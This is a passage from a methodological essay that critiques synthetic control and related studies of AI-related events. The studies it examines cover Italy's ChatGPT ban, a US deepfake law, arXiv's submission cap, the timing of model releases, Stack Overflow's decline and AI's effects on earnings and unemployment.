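Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Xu's generalized synthetic control to test whether Italians evaded the ban. They measured Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. Their data cover 25 EU countries over the 15 working days before the ban and the five after it.

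On the first working day of the ban, the index of VPN searches was 52 points above its counterfactual, and over the week it averaged 21 points above. Google sets a country's busiest day to 100 on this index, so the first-day rise was about half of Italy's peak search level. Use of Tor bridges (hard-to-block entry points) rose by about 10 per cent (p = 0.039), but use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

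The confidence intervals come from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new shocks from the model's errors and re-estimates the effect each time. The bootstrap therefore treats only these shocks as random. That seems reasonable for the VPN searches, because the jump came on the first working day of a surprise ban and faded within days, and it is hard to think of another factor that would cause this in Italy alone. The smaller change in Tor use is less certain. A placebo test over the 25 countries would be useful, though its p-value could not be lower than 0.04.

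### What happened to programmers

The same paper compares more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian users with a listed employer or other organisation became 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish a software release on a given day. The average daily chance was 2.4 per cent, so the paper reports a fall of about 50 per cent.

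That figure is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95 per cent interval from a fall of about 9 per cent to one of about 91 per cent. It was also the only significant estimate of the eight for those two days. If the ban had no effect on anything and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three.

A larger study replaced this one a year later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) follow more than 36,000 users, add Spain to the comparison, and use the four working days (Monday to Thursday) before and after the ban began. They find no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output, although users closed fewer issues (bug reports or change requests).

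Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their probability of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23 per cent, and a measure of how often project owners accepted their changes rose by almost half. After a correction for the number of tests, the result for accepted changes remains strong, but the increase in output is no longer significant at the 5 per cent level.

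The ban's timing was equally unrelated to the outcome in both papers, but the main result changed from a fall of half to no overall effect. Such timing removes one source of bias, but not the problems caused by rare outcomes, small samples or running many tests.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) uses both the start and the end of the ban to estimate its effects. It follows 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban, and the four weeks after it. This is a clear improvement on using only the start, because an unrelated event would have to begin and end with the ban to produce the same pattern.

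Productivity, measured by the number of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and then returned to about its previous level. The number of new programming languages that developers took up fell by 8.4 per cent, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

The paper also attributes a 9.6 per cent rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, to ChatGPT access. But this figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Developers could use ChatGPT in both periods, so the figure doesn't measure the difference between having the tool and not having it. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, although regaining ChatGPT may have had a delayed effect.

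The weekly estimates also complicate the productivity result. Each estimate is the difference between Italy and the comparison countries, relative to the week before the ban. The table averages these estimates over four-week blocks.

| Period | Italian productivity |
|---|---|
| Weeks 8 to 5 before the ban | +4.2% |
| Weeks 4 to 1 before the ban | −0.7% |
| During the ban | −4.7% |
| After the ban | +0.8% |

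If the ban were dated four weeks early, the data would show a fall of about 5 points, slightly more than the 4-point fall when it actually began. No single earlier week differs significantly from the last week before the ban, and Bonabi and colleagues take this as support for parallel trends. But their estimate of 6.4 per cent compares the ban period with all eight weeks before it, so the earlier decline makes the estimate larger.

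The recovery is better evidence of an effect, because a continuing decline would have lowered productivity further. The largest falls came in the first and fourth weeks of the ban. The fourth week included Italy's national holiday on Tuesday 25 April. The model adjusts for the number of working days but not for people who also took the Monday off.

The two larger studies reach opposite results for beginners. Bonabi and colleagues (2025) find that the newest quarter of users became 15.2 per cent less productive, while Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) find that less experienced users produced more. Both could be right, because Kreitmeir and Raschky measure whether a user did anything on a given day in the first week, while Bonabi and colleagues count actions over four weeks. More beginners may have done something each day while the busiest ones did less. The studies also define experience differently.

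Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Claude and Bard during the ChatGPT ban, but Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of May 2024 for Claude and July 2023 for Bard. If those dates are right, neither was available then. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, remained available, so the ban did not remove every AI tool.

### Thousands of users but one country

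Both GitHub studies cluster their standard errors by user, which allows one person's results to be correlated over time but treats different people as independent. The margin of error therefore doesn't account for events that affect all Italian programmers in the same week.

Accounting for shocks shared by all Italian users can make a barely significant result insignificant. In the 2024 study, one estimate for less experienced users is a rise of 2.16 points, with a standard error of 1.07. If the shared shocks had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error would be √(1.07² + 1²) = 1.46, and the estimate would be 1.5 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0. Adding more Italian users would not reduce the error from shared shocks.

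Kreitmeir and Raschky repeat their estimate for the weekend before their sample begins and for the week before Easter 2022, and find no similar pattern in either period. This is the right kind of check, but two dates are too few to show how much Italy usually differs from its neighbours. A placebo test over countries would be no better, because with three comparison countries its lowest possible p-value is 0.25.

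Researchers have used the same four weeks to study many outcomes, including consumer reviews in Gu and Spann (2025), *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*. As they test more outcomes, more results will be statistically significant by chance. The studies also depend on the same event, so one unusual feature of Italy in April 2023 could affect several of them.

### A US law against sexual deepfakes

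The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro estimate how the posting of sexual deepfakes on three websites changed after the House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025.

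This date is much less random than Italy's. Congress had failed to pass similar bills in 2023 and 2024, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write that the spread of generative AI made a national law more urgent. Lawmakers were thus responding to growth in the activity that the study measures.

Within a week, on 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for this material, closed after a service provider withdrew. Nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure. The study treats the vote and the closure as one event because their effects can't be separated. If the law deterred 200 posts a week and the closure sent 300 to other sites, the combined effect would be an increase of 100, and the law would wrongly appear to have increased posting. The study therefore can't show whether the law deterred anyone, although it sometimes attributes the increase to the Act alone.

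The study compares the sections of three sites most closely connected with deepfakes to the same sites' other pornographic sections, using about 25 weeks before the vote and 23 after it. One site is 4chan, a message board where users post without names, and the study does not name the other two. It counts contributors as new if they had not posted in the previous two months.

| Site and section | Outcome | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
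|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

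The ranks come from the placebo test that compares each section's squared gaps after the vote with those before it. 4chan has ten boards, so its lowest possible p-value is 0.100. The paper marks any result at its lowest possible p-value as significant, so a law with no effect would give a significant result on 4chan one time in ten.

The test treats the choice of section as random, but a law about non-consensual images was bound to affect a deepfake section. Deepfake sections are also the most exposed to improvements in AI image tools. If those tools became better or cheaper in spring 2025, the deepfake sections could have ranked first on all three sites even without the law, so the agreement between sites is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it seems. By Firpo and Possebom's formula, the p-value for site A rises above 0.05 if its deepfake section was even 1.4 times as likely as any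 other to be treated.

Imbens and Viviano's approach would require donors that match the treated section's exposure to AI image tools, and most ordinary pornographic sections don't. Communities that share AI images of invented characters might be better donors, because they benefit from the same tools but the law is not aimed at them.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increases mainly as activity that moved between platforms. But most of the increase is unlikely to have come from MrDeepfakes, which had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. The estimated increase is 737 a week on site A and 3,294 on 4chan. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, and a request on 4chan is not equivalent to a finished video, but new demand or better tools probably still explain much of the increase.

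### An increase that began before the vote

On site A, posts about deepfakes were below the synthetic control in November and December 2024. They began to rise above it in mid-March 2025 and were clearly above it by mid-April, so a closure in May can't have caused the rise.

Users may have anticipated the Act, since the Senate had passed it in February. Britain's Online Safety Act is another possible cause. Ofcom, the communications regulator, announced its enforcement programme on 3 March and set 16 March as the deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content. All three sites had to comply, but only site A shows an increase at that time. Or the deepfake section may have been growing faster than the others throughout, which would produce a gap that starts below zero and ends above it.

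As a check, moving the treatment date back to 16 March raised the average gap in posts only from 737.1 to 762.7 a week, but it raised the error ratio from 79.1 to 634.9. For new contributors, the average gap fell slightly, from 111.2 to 102.7, while the ratio rose from 25.8 to 201.7.

The ratio of later to earlier error probably rose mostly because the earlier error fell, since the average later gap barely changed. The original date counted the six weeks from mid-March to late April as untreated, although the section was already diverging from its synthetic control. Suppose the average squared gap was 1 in the first 19 weeks and 30 in the next six. The average over all 25 weeks would be (19 × 1 + 6 × 30)/25, or about 8. Moving the date back would remove those six weeks and reduce the earlier error from 8 to 1, enough to explain an eightfold rise in the ratio. The new date also leaves only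 19 weeks for fitting the weights, so the synthetic control can match more of the noise.

The higher ratio is therefore good evidence that something changed before the vote, but not that the Act caused the change. The p-value stays at 1/27 because the section already ranked first. If the British deadline or a new image tool caused the increase in March, backdating wrongly adds that increase to the Act's estimated effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the two laws, but still call the main effect robust.

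### An outage and shared users

The problem is different for 4chan because the House voted three days after an outage ended. An incident took the site offline from 14 to 25 April, and activity on all the boards did not return to its earlier trend until about 19 May. The request board was below its synthetic control before the outage and rose above it soon after the vote.

Some of these posts may have been requests that people couldn't make during the outage. The board received roughly 10,000 posts a week, so 11 days offline could have created a backlog of about 16,000. The estimated excess over 23 weeks is about 76,000, so a backlog explains at most about a fifth of it. The outage could have had a more lasting effect if it changed which users came back. It also makes the earlier match look better than it was, because the gap is zero when nobody can post on any board.

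Spillovers also arise when the donors are sections of the same site. If members post deepfakes instead of other material, posts in the deepfake section rise while posts in the donor sections fall, so the gap can count a single post twice. If new users arrive from MrDeepfakes and post all over the site, the donors rise too and the estimate is too small. The Act also covers real images, so it may have reduced posting in donor sections such as the one for voyeur images on site B, which would make the deepfake sections appear to grow even if they had not changed.

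Users on site B choose their own labels, and "AI-generated" was a recent addition to the list. Posts labelled as celebrities fell below their synthetic control while posts labelled as AI-generated rose above theirs, so some users may have changed labels, as the paper acknowledges. The study gives good reason to doubt that the Act and the closure quickly suppressed deepfakes on these sites, but much less reason to think they increased them.

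### A limit on papers that followed a surge in papers

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, offers a case in which the outcome itself determined the date. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that they rose again in October, to 42,152.

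The 4.4 per cent increase in submissions between the two months is weak evidence that the cap failed. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 2.9 per cent a month, so the trend alone would have taken them to about 41,500. The other 600 or so could easily be due to seasonal or random variation. If growth was accelerating, the cap may have prevented a much larger increase.

The cap covers every subject on arXiv, so a synthetic control would need donors from outside arXiv, such as other preprint servers. Those servers are also receiving more papers because of AI, but perhaps not to the same degree. They may also attract papers that the cap kept off arXiv, which would raise the counterfactual and make the cap look more effective than it was.

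A placebo test over dates would be misleading here, because arXiv would have had little reason to introduce a cap when submissions were low.

arXiv had also changed other rules. The Decoder reported that it had tightened its treatment of review and position papers in computer science, which moderators had previously accepted at their discretion. In July 2026, CERN Courier (2026) described a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. Either change could reduce submissions after October.

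Comparing submitters would be more informative than comparing servers. The cap directly restricts people who used to submit more than two papers a month, but not those who usually submitted one, so a researcher could compare the two groups in the same field and month. However, frequent submitters may rely more on AI, in which case their submissions would respond more to its spread. Their co-authors can also submit papers in their place, which would move papers from the treated group to the comparison group.

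### A data law that starts as AI spreads

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act passed in 2023, but its main provisions take effect only in 2026–27. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) propose a plan to evaluate it. Part of the plan is to estimate the Act's effect on foreign investment in data-intensive industries by comparing India with a synthetic control made from countries without a comprehensive data law.

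The paper warns that the law starts just as generative AI and AI agents are spreading through Indian firms, and it recommends comparing India with donors that had the same technology without the regulation. This is the right aim, but the donors also have to respond to AI as strongly as India does, and India has an unusually large industry that provides software and office services to foreign companies.

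AI could attract investment to that industry or reduce foreign demand for its work. If synthetic India responds less strongly than India does, the law would look better than it is in the first case and worse in the second. As in the licensing example, data from before the surge can't show which donors have the right loading.

Anticipation makes the problem harder to avoid. Firms have known about the law since 2023 and may have changed their plans before its main provisions applied. Moving the treatment date back to 2023 to capture those changes would put it close to the start of widespread chatbot use.

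A more promising part of the plan uses the law's heavier duties on firms that the government designates as significant users of personal data. Once the government sets a threshold, researchers could compare firms just above it with firms just below it. Both groups would probably have similar access to AI, so the effect of its spread would mostly cancel out. This comparison would estimate the effect of the extra duties near the threshold, not the effect of the whole law on foreign investment.

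The plan was published before any results existed, but it doesn't list the donor countries or include a method for calculating the synthetic control's margin of error. Researchers would have to settle both before seeing results to get the full benefit of publishing a plan in advance.

### The EU AI Act and moving dates

No credible synthetic control estimate of the EU AI Act's effects appears to exist yet, and none is well known for US state AI laws or China's AI rules.

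The closest European example concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) uses synthetic controls to estimate the law's effect on website use. In one check, the researchers matched donors on their share of EU traffic instead of requiring them to come from the same industry. The short-term estimate nearly doubled, from −3.79 to −7.07 per cent, and the long-term estimate changed from −5.77 to −4.21 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant.

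The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and applied it from May 2018 as scheduled, so a change in web traffic that spring could not have influenced the date. The AI Act's timetable is less settled. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. It did so mainly because the necessary technical standards were late, but the proposal was also part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

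Even a proposed delay makes the treatment date harder to choose. Firms preparing for August 2026 may have slowed down when they learned they might get more time. A study that uses the original date would count this response as part of the pre-treatment data. Starting the treatment in 2024, when the EU adopted the Act, avoids that mistake, but the researcher then has to estimate what would have happened without the Act over several years of rapid change in AI, using a synthetic control fitted mostly to earlier data.

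Competitive pressure could also bias the estimate. If lawmakers delay a rule while European firms struggle against foreign rivals and apply it once conditions improve, the recovery could make the rule look less harmful to business than it is, unless the donors recover just as strongly.

The EU's 27 member states get the rules together and share many economic shocks, so they don't provide 27 independent tests. Countries outside the EU may not be clean donors, because a company that changes a product to comply with the AI Act may sell the same version everywhere.

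US states offer more potential donors, but the dates their AI laws take effect can change too. In August 2025, Colorado postponed its AI law from February to June 2026 after months of dispute about its burden on business. A delay allows a fair comparison only if it is unrelated to the law's likely effects, which probably isn't the case here.

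## Studies of AI model releases

Model releases are harder to study than local rules, even though release dates are well known and the date a law takes effect can change. When Italy lost access to ChatGPT, programmers in the rest of Europe still had it and could serve as a comparison. But almost no untreated units remain after a company puts a model on sale worldwide.

Researchers usually compare units that AI affects a lot with units that it affects less, and call the first group treated. They therefore estimate the difference between the effects on the two groups. If a release reduces weekly posts by 30 on a programming forum and by 10 on a tax forum, the comparison gives an effect of −20 rather than −30.

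In the factor model, the spread of AI is a factor, and a unit's exposure to AI is its loading on that factor. A synthetic control removes whatever moves the treated unit and its donors equally, including the part of AI's effect that they share. It also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at about the same time and affected the exposed units more, such as a rise in interest rates.

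Adoption is gradual too. If the share of workers using a new tool rises steadily from zero to 60 per cent over three years, it averages only 5 per cent over the first six months. A study of those six months would find about a twelfth of the effect at 60 per cent use. Extending the study to three years will capture more of the effect, but by then several better models will have come out and the economy may have changed.

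### Whether laboratories time releases to their rivals

Major releases often come close together. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, 5 February 2026 (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches*, 2026). According to a NeoAI blog post (2026), which is weak evidence for such a detail, both companies had planned to launch at the same time, and Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes to be first.

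A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2 had followed Google's Gemini 3, which "kicked off a flurry" of announcements, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026). Later in 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Some commentators think American laboratories hold back trained models so they can respond to rivals' releases. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds the order of events consistent with this, but adds that "no public evidence confirms it".

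Chance alone would produce many such sequences. If three laboratories each released six major models a year on random working days, at least two laboratories would release on the same day in about one year in three. After any given release, the chance of a rival release within the next five working days would be about one in five. The cases above are therefore weak evidence of deliberate timing. Internal launch plans that show a laboratory moving its release date after a rival's announcement would be much stronger evidence.

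Whether a release's timing matters depends on the outcome being studied. Moving a launch by a few days makes no difference to a study of yearly employment, but it could seriously distort a study of daily share prices. If a laboratory speeds up its work by months during a surge in competition, the timing is a problem for any outcome that the surge also affects. When two releases coincide, even by accident, no estimator can separate their effects unless some people had access to only one of the models.

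*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases by five leading developers and 36 by others. Firms with a high "AI beta", meaning that their shares respond strongly to AI, outperformed firms with a low one around the major releases. The longest window runs from the release to five trading days after it, so a window for Kimi K3 could easily include the release of Claude Opus 5.

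The study adjusts returns for the market and other standard factors, but high-beta firms are by definition more exposed to AI. If laboratories tend to release models when enthusiasm for AI is already rising, these firms would outperform in the release windows even if investors learned nothing from the releases.

### A tool that reached Australia later

Researchers can make a better comparison when a company launches a product in some countries before others. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October, 11 weeks before users in Australia.

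*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses Australia as the control. Its baseline is the 65 weeks before Change.org began testing its AI tool, and it excludes the 26 weeks of testing. People in all four countries could also use general chatbots, but signs of such use were similar across the countries before the launch, so the effect of those chatbots probably cancels out.

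Access to the tool made the median petition 53.6 words longer (95 per cent interval 47.1 to 60.2). The median had been 110 words before. Petitions also became about 23 per cent more similar to one another. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the interval (−6.4 to 1.3) includes zero, so there is no sign that the tool made petitions more successful.

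Corpus and colleagues cluster their standard errors by month, which holds the four countries fixed and treats each month's disturbances as random. This is closest to the view that only shocks are random, although it also picks up factors that vary independently from month to month. Their interval doesn't account for unit confounding, so it would leave out the error that would result if the company delayed the Australian launch for a reason connected with how Australians write or respond to petitions, or if Australia drifted away from the other countries for the whole 11 weeks.

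The intervals are probably also too narrow, because only three of the 18 months come after the launch. The paper uses a *t*-distribution with 17 degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.11. If the three later months largely determine the precision, two degrees of freedom would be more realistic, and the multiplier would be 4.30. The interval for length would then run from about 40 to 67 words, and the one for comments from −10.4 to 5.3 points. The interval for length would still be far from zero, but the one for comments would be consistent with a large effect in either direction.

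Other events could have affected the comments. War between Israel and Hamas began five days after the launch, and Australians voted in a referendum on Indigenous representation on 14 October. Petitions on either subject may have drawn unusual attention. But neither event would make petitions in three countries about 50 words longer for 11 weeks, so the tool is by far the most likely cause of the added length.

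A design-based test couldn't give a p-value below 0.25, because there are only four ways to choose three treated countries out of four. Including New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, would raise the number of possible choices to 20 and lower the minimum p-value to 0.05. Their trends were too different for the main comparison, but Corpus and colleagues use both countries in a synthetic control and get results consistent with the original ones.

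### Where ChatGPT was available

Access to ChatGPT also differed between countries, but for reasons that make the comparison much worse. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares GitHub activity in 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT from the start with activity in 27 where it did not. The data include 11 quarters from before the release. The table gives the paper's estimates per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets.

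| Outcome | Baseline mean | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code uploads | 742 | 899 (147) | 595 (437) | 646 (146) |
| Projects | 1,098 | 1,657 (342) | 465 (621) | 205 (134) |
| Developer accounts | 527 | 579 (109) | 14 (204) | 52 (46) |

The difference-in-differences estimate for developer accounts can't be right, because it implies that access to ChatGPT more than doubled the total number of accounts, including old and inactive ones, within a few quarters. Countries with more developers add more of them each year. If accounts grow by 20 per cent everywhere, a country with 1,000 gains 200 and a country with 100 gains 20. If only the larger country has access to ChatGPT, the method counts the extra 180 accounts as an effect of that access. Weighting the countries and quarters reduces the estimate by about 90 per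 cent.

The weighted estimate for code uploads is still 87 per cent of the baseline. Bonabi and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT during Italy's ban reduced a similar measure of output by only 6.4 per cent. The measures differ, but a gap this wide suggests that the country comparison is still heavily biased.

In an interview with GitHub, Quispe said he preferred synthetic difference-in-differences because parallel trends did not hold and 11 quarters were too few for a precise synthetic control. But that estimator's weights must be estimated from the same 11 quarters, most of which fell in the pandemic. The length of the period after the release is also unclear. The paper describes two treated quarters, but the 2,352 observations in its results equal 147 countries times 16 quarters, which would extend the data to the end of 2023.

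Quispe and Grijalba calculate standard errors with a bootstrap that resamples whole countries. This follows Imbens and Viviano's view, which requires the leftover loadings to be unrelated to which countries are treated.

OpenAI and governments decided which countries had access to ChatGPT, and those without it included Russia and China. Many Russian programmers emigrated in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, which would have lowered activity in Russia and raised it in countries that had ChatGPT. The bootstrap interval doesn't account for this unit confounding, and adding more countries of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

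### Stack Overflow

The best-known early estimate concerns Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with four sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two covered mathematics, in which early ChatGPT was weak, and two served programmers in Russia and China. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15 per cent on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25 per cent by late April 2023.

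These standard errors are also clustered by month, and they give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 24 per cent for the average fall. The interval accounts for monthly shocks but not for the chance that Stack Overflow would have diverged from the other four sites anyway. With only five sites, a placebo test could not give a p-value below 0.2.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, or roughly 12 per cent of their 2022 level. If the other sites had been stable, this trend alone would have produced a fall of about 8 per cent between the midpoints of the two periods. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues added trends for each site and got similar results. But Stack Overflow also banned ChatGPT-written answers less than a week after the model's release, so the estimate combines the effects of the model and the ban.

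They regarded 25 per cent as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably reduced posts on the comparison sites as well. They didn't extend the comparison beyond the first six months because good models had become available in Russia and China and AI had improved at mathematics. Donor units can therefore stop being valid within a year or two of a release. They cite a synthetic control study by Burtch and colleagues that estimated the fall at about 20 per cent within 15 weeks.

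Later data leave little doubt that Stack Overflow declined because of AI, although they can't show how much any one release contributed. New questions per month fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Counts vary by source. For December 2025, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 3,314 and KIberblick gives 4,166.

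If the number of questions had kept falling after November 2022 at its average rate since the March 2014 peak, there would still have been about 82,000 in September 2026. A modest mismatch in loadings could explain much of a 15 per cent fall, but not a 99 per cent fall.

The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest that AI was responsible. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) found that questions became longer and harder after ChatGPT's release, compared with the same months a year earlier. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before the release to 6.7 per cent three years later, and advanced ones rose from about 13 to 58 per cent. Combining these shares with KIberblick's counts suggests that the number of advanced questions still fell by more than 80 per cent and the number of basic ones by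 about 99 per cent. Advanced questions are therefore not an untreated comparison group either.

The decline did not extend to every place where people ask for help. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

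Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found that different types of community had often diverged by as much as the effects other researchers reported. Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18 per cent after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002), but these communities had already been shrinking by about 18 per cent a year relative to the hobby ones, so the fall alone is not good evidence that ChatGPT had an effect.

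The p-value is so low because the standard errors are clustered by community. Clustering treats each community's changes as random but doesn't account for a trend that a whole group shares. The earlier dates reveal such trends, but they provide far fewer than 66 independent tests, because each comparison spans 18 months and only about four fit between January 2017 and the release without overlapping.

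### Earnings and unemployment

Studies of jobs have no untreated group. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compares American occupations in monthly survey data from January 2010 to August 2025. It measures an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that appear in a sample of several million prompts to Claude. Occupations with above-median exposure count as treated from ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

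The paper applies synthetic difference-in-differences to each treated occupation separately and averages the results. By this estimate, weekly earnings rose by $89 in 2010 prices, and unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points, which the paper treats as negligible. Plain difference-in-differences gives increases of $95.7 (standard error 19.9) and 1.2 percentage points (standard error 0.2). The paper describes a bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions for the synthetic estimates, but its text and tables report standard errors only for the plain ones.

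The plain estimate for unemployment is six standard errors from zero, but Chen and colleagues doubt that it is causal because the two groups had clearly moved differently before the release. Less exposed occupations had higher unemployment, which probably fell further as the economy recovered from the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The method counts this larger fall as a rise in unemployment in the more exposed occupations.

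Interest rates may also have played a part. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, and technology companies were cutting jobs by the time ChatGPT came out. The most exposed occupations involve a lot of writing and coding, so technology hiring may well affect them more than others. For example, if each extra percentage point on interest rates raised their unemployment by 0.05 points more than that of their synthetic controls, and rates after the release were 4 points above those in the weighted earlier months, this would add 0.2 points, which is the whole estimate.

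Period weights can't fully solve this problem. The Federal Reserve's main rate averaged nearly 5 per cent after the release but had never been above 4 per cent in the earlier data, so no weighted average of earlier months reproduces it. The donor weights would have to match how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, but rates changed little for most of the earlier period. Unemployment moved most in spring 2020, so the weights probably match mainly how occupations responded to lockdowns.

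Weak technology hiring should also have lowered earnings in exposed occupations, so it can't explain the gain of $89 and may have reduced it. But between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the other half. An average effect of $89 over the period is hard to reconcile with a difference of $45 at the end of it, unless part of the gap opened before the release or earnings in the synthetic controls grew unusually slowly.

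The survey also changed how it records very high earnings. Until April 2024 it recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. After that it used the average for the top 3 per cent of earners, which is higher. Chen and colleagues mention the change but describe no correction for it, and they find that earnings in exposed occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025.

Suppose the change added $1,500 to the recorded earnings of 8 per cent of workers in exposed occupations and 2 per cent in the others. The gap in mean earnings between the two groups would widen by $90, or about $62 in 2010 prices. Because the new rule covers 17 of the 33 months after the release, it would add about $32 to the average effect. A simple check would be to compare median earnings, which the rule hardly affects in most occupations.

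The plain standard errors are clustered, presumably by occupation, so they use the same approach as the bootstrap in the GitHub study and have the same weakness. Coders are classified as exposed because of the work they do, which also makes them dependent on technology hiring. The standard errors don't account for this unit confounding.

### A surge in mathematics papers

Sometimes researchers see the outcome change but can't tell which release caused it. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, study a sudden increase in mathematics papers on arXiv in the months before arXiv introduced its submission cap. Its mathematics lists had 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. The actual count was also 11.9 per cent higher than the 42,113 entries in a synthetic control built from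 18 other subjects and fitted to data from 2018 to 2025. Other choices of donor subjects and starting years that fit the earlier data well give differences of 9.6 to 14.9 per cent.

Researchers in the donor subjects also used AI. The synthetic control's estimate for mathematics is 19.3 per cent higher than the actual number of entries in the same months of 2025, and AI probably caused some of that growth. The gap between mathematics and its synthetic control therefore measures how much faster mathematics grew than subjects that were also using AI, which could be much less than AI's full effect on mathematics. Some papers are also listed under several subjects, so a surge in mathematics can directly raise the donor subjects' totals.

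The main test follows the design-based view. Mathematics had the largest ratio of later to earlier error among 15 subjects, which gives a p-value of 1/15 (0.067), the lowest possible with that many subjects. AI's progress in mathematics was a good independent reason to study the subject, but Nee and colleagues studied it because of its surge, and the p-value doesn't account for a choice made after seeing the outcome. If researchers always study the subject with the most striking surge, that subject will often rank first even if AI had no effect.

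Nee and colleagues also tested the method's predictions for earlier years. For each year, they fitted the weights to data up to the end of the previous year and compared the prediction for January to August with the actual number. The gaps were 1.1 per cent in 2023, 1.9 per cent in 2024 and −6.6 per cent in 2025. The paper claims no AI effect for 2025, so the method can be wrong by more than half the size of the 2026 gap.

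The root-mean-square of these three errors is 4.0 per cent. If the errors are independent, normal and centred on zero, a *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 25 per cent for the 2026 gap. The surge still looks unusual, but three earlier years are too few to rule out a large prediction error. Ranking the four years gives a p-value of 0.25.

The paper's other evidence on timing is weaker than it appears. The gaps for the full years 2022 to 2025 are all below 2 per cent, which the paper presents as evidence that the break came in 2026. But the weights were fitted to those years, which keeps the gaps small. In 2025 the fitted gap was −1.9 per cent, far smaller than the error when the method was used to predict most of that year. Fitting the weights to an unusually weak 2025 may also have given more weight to donors that grew slowly, which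 would lower the counterfactual for 2026.

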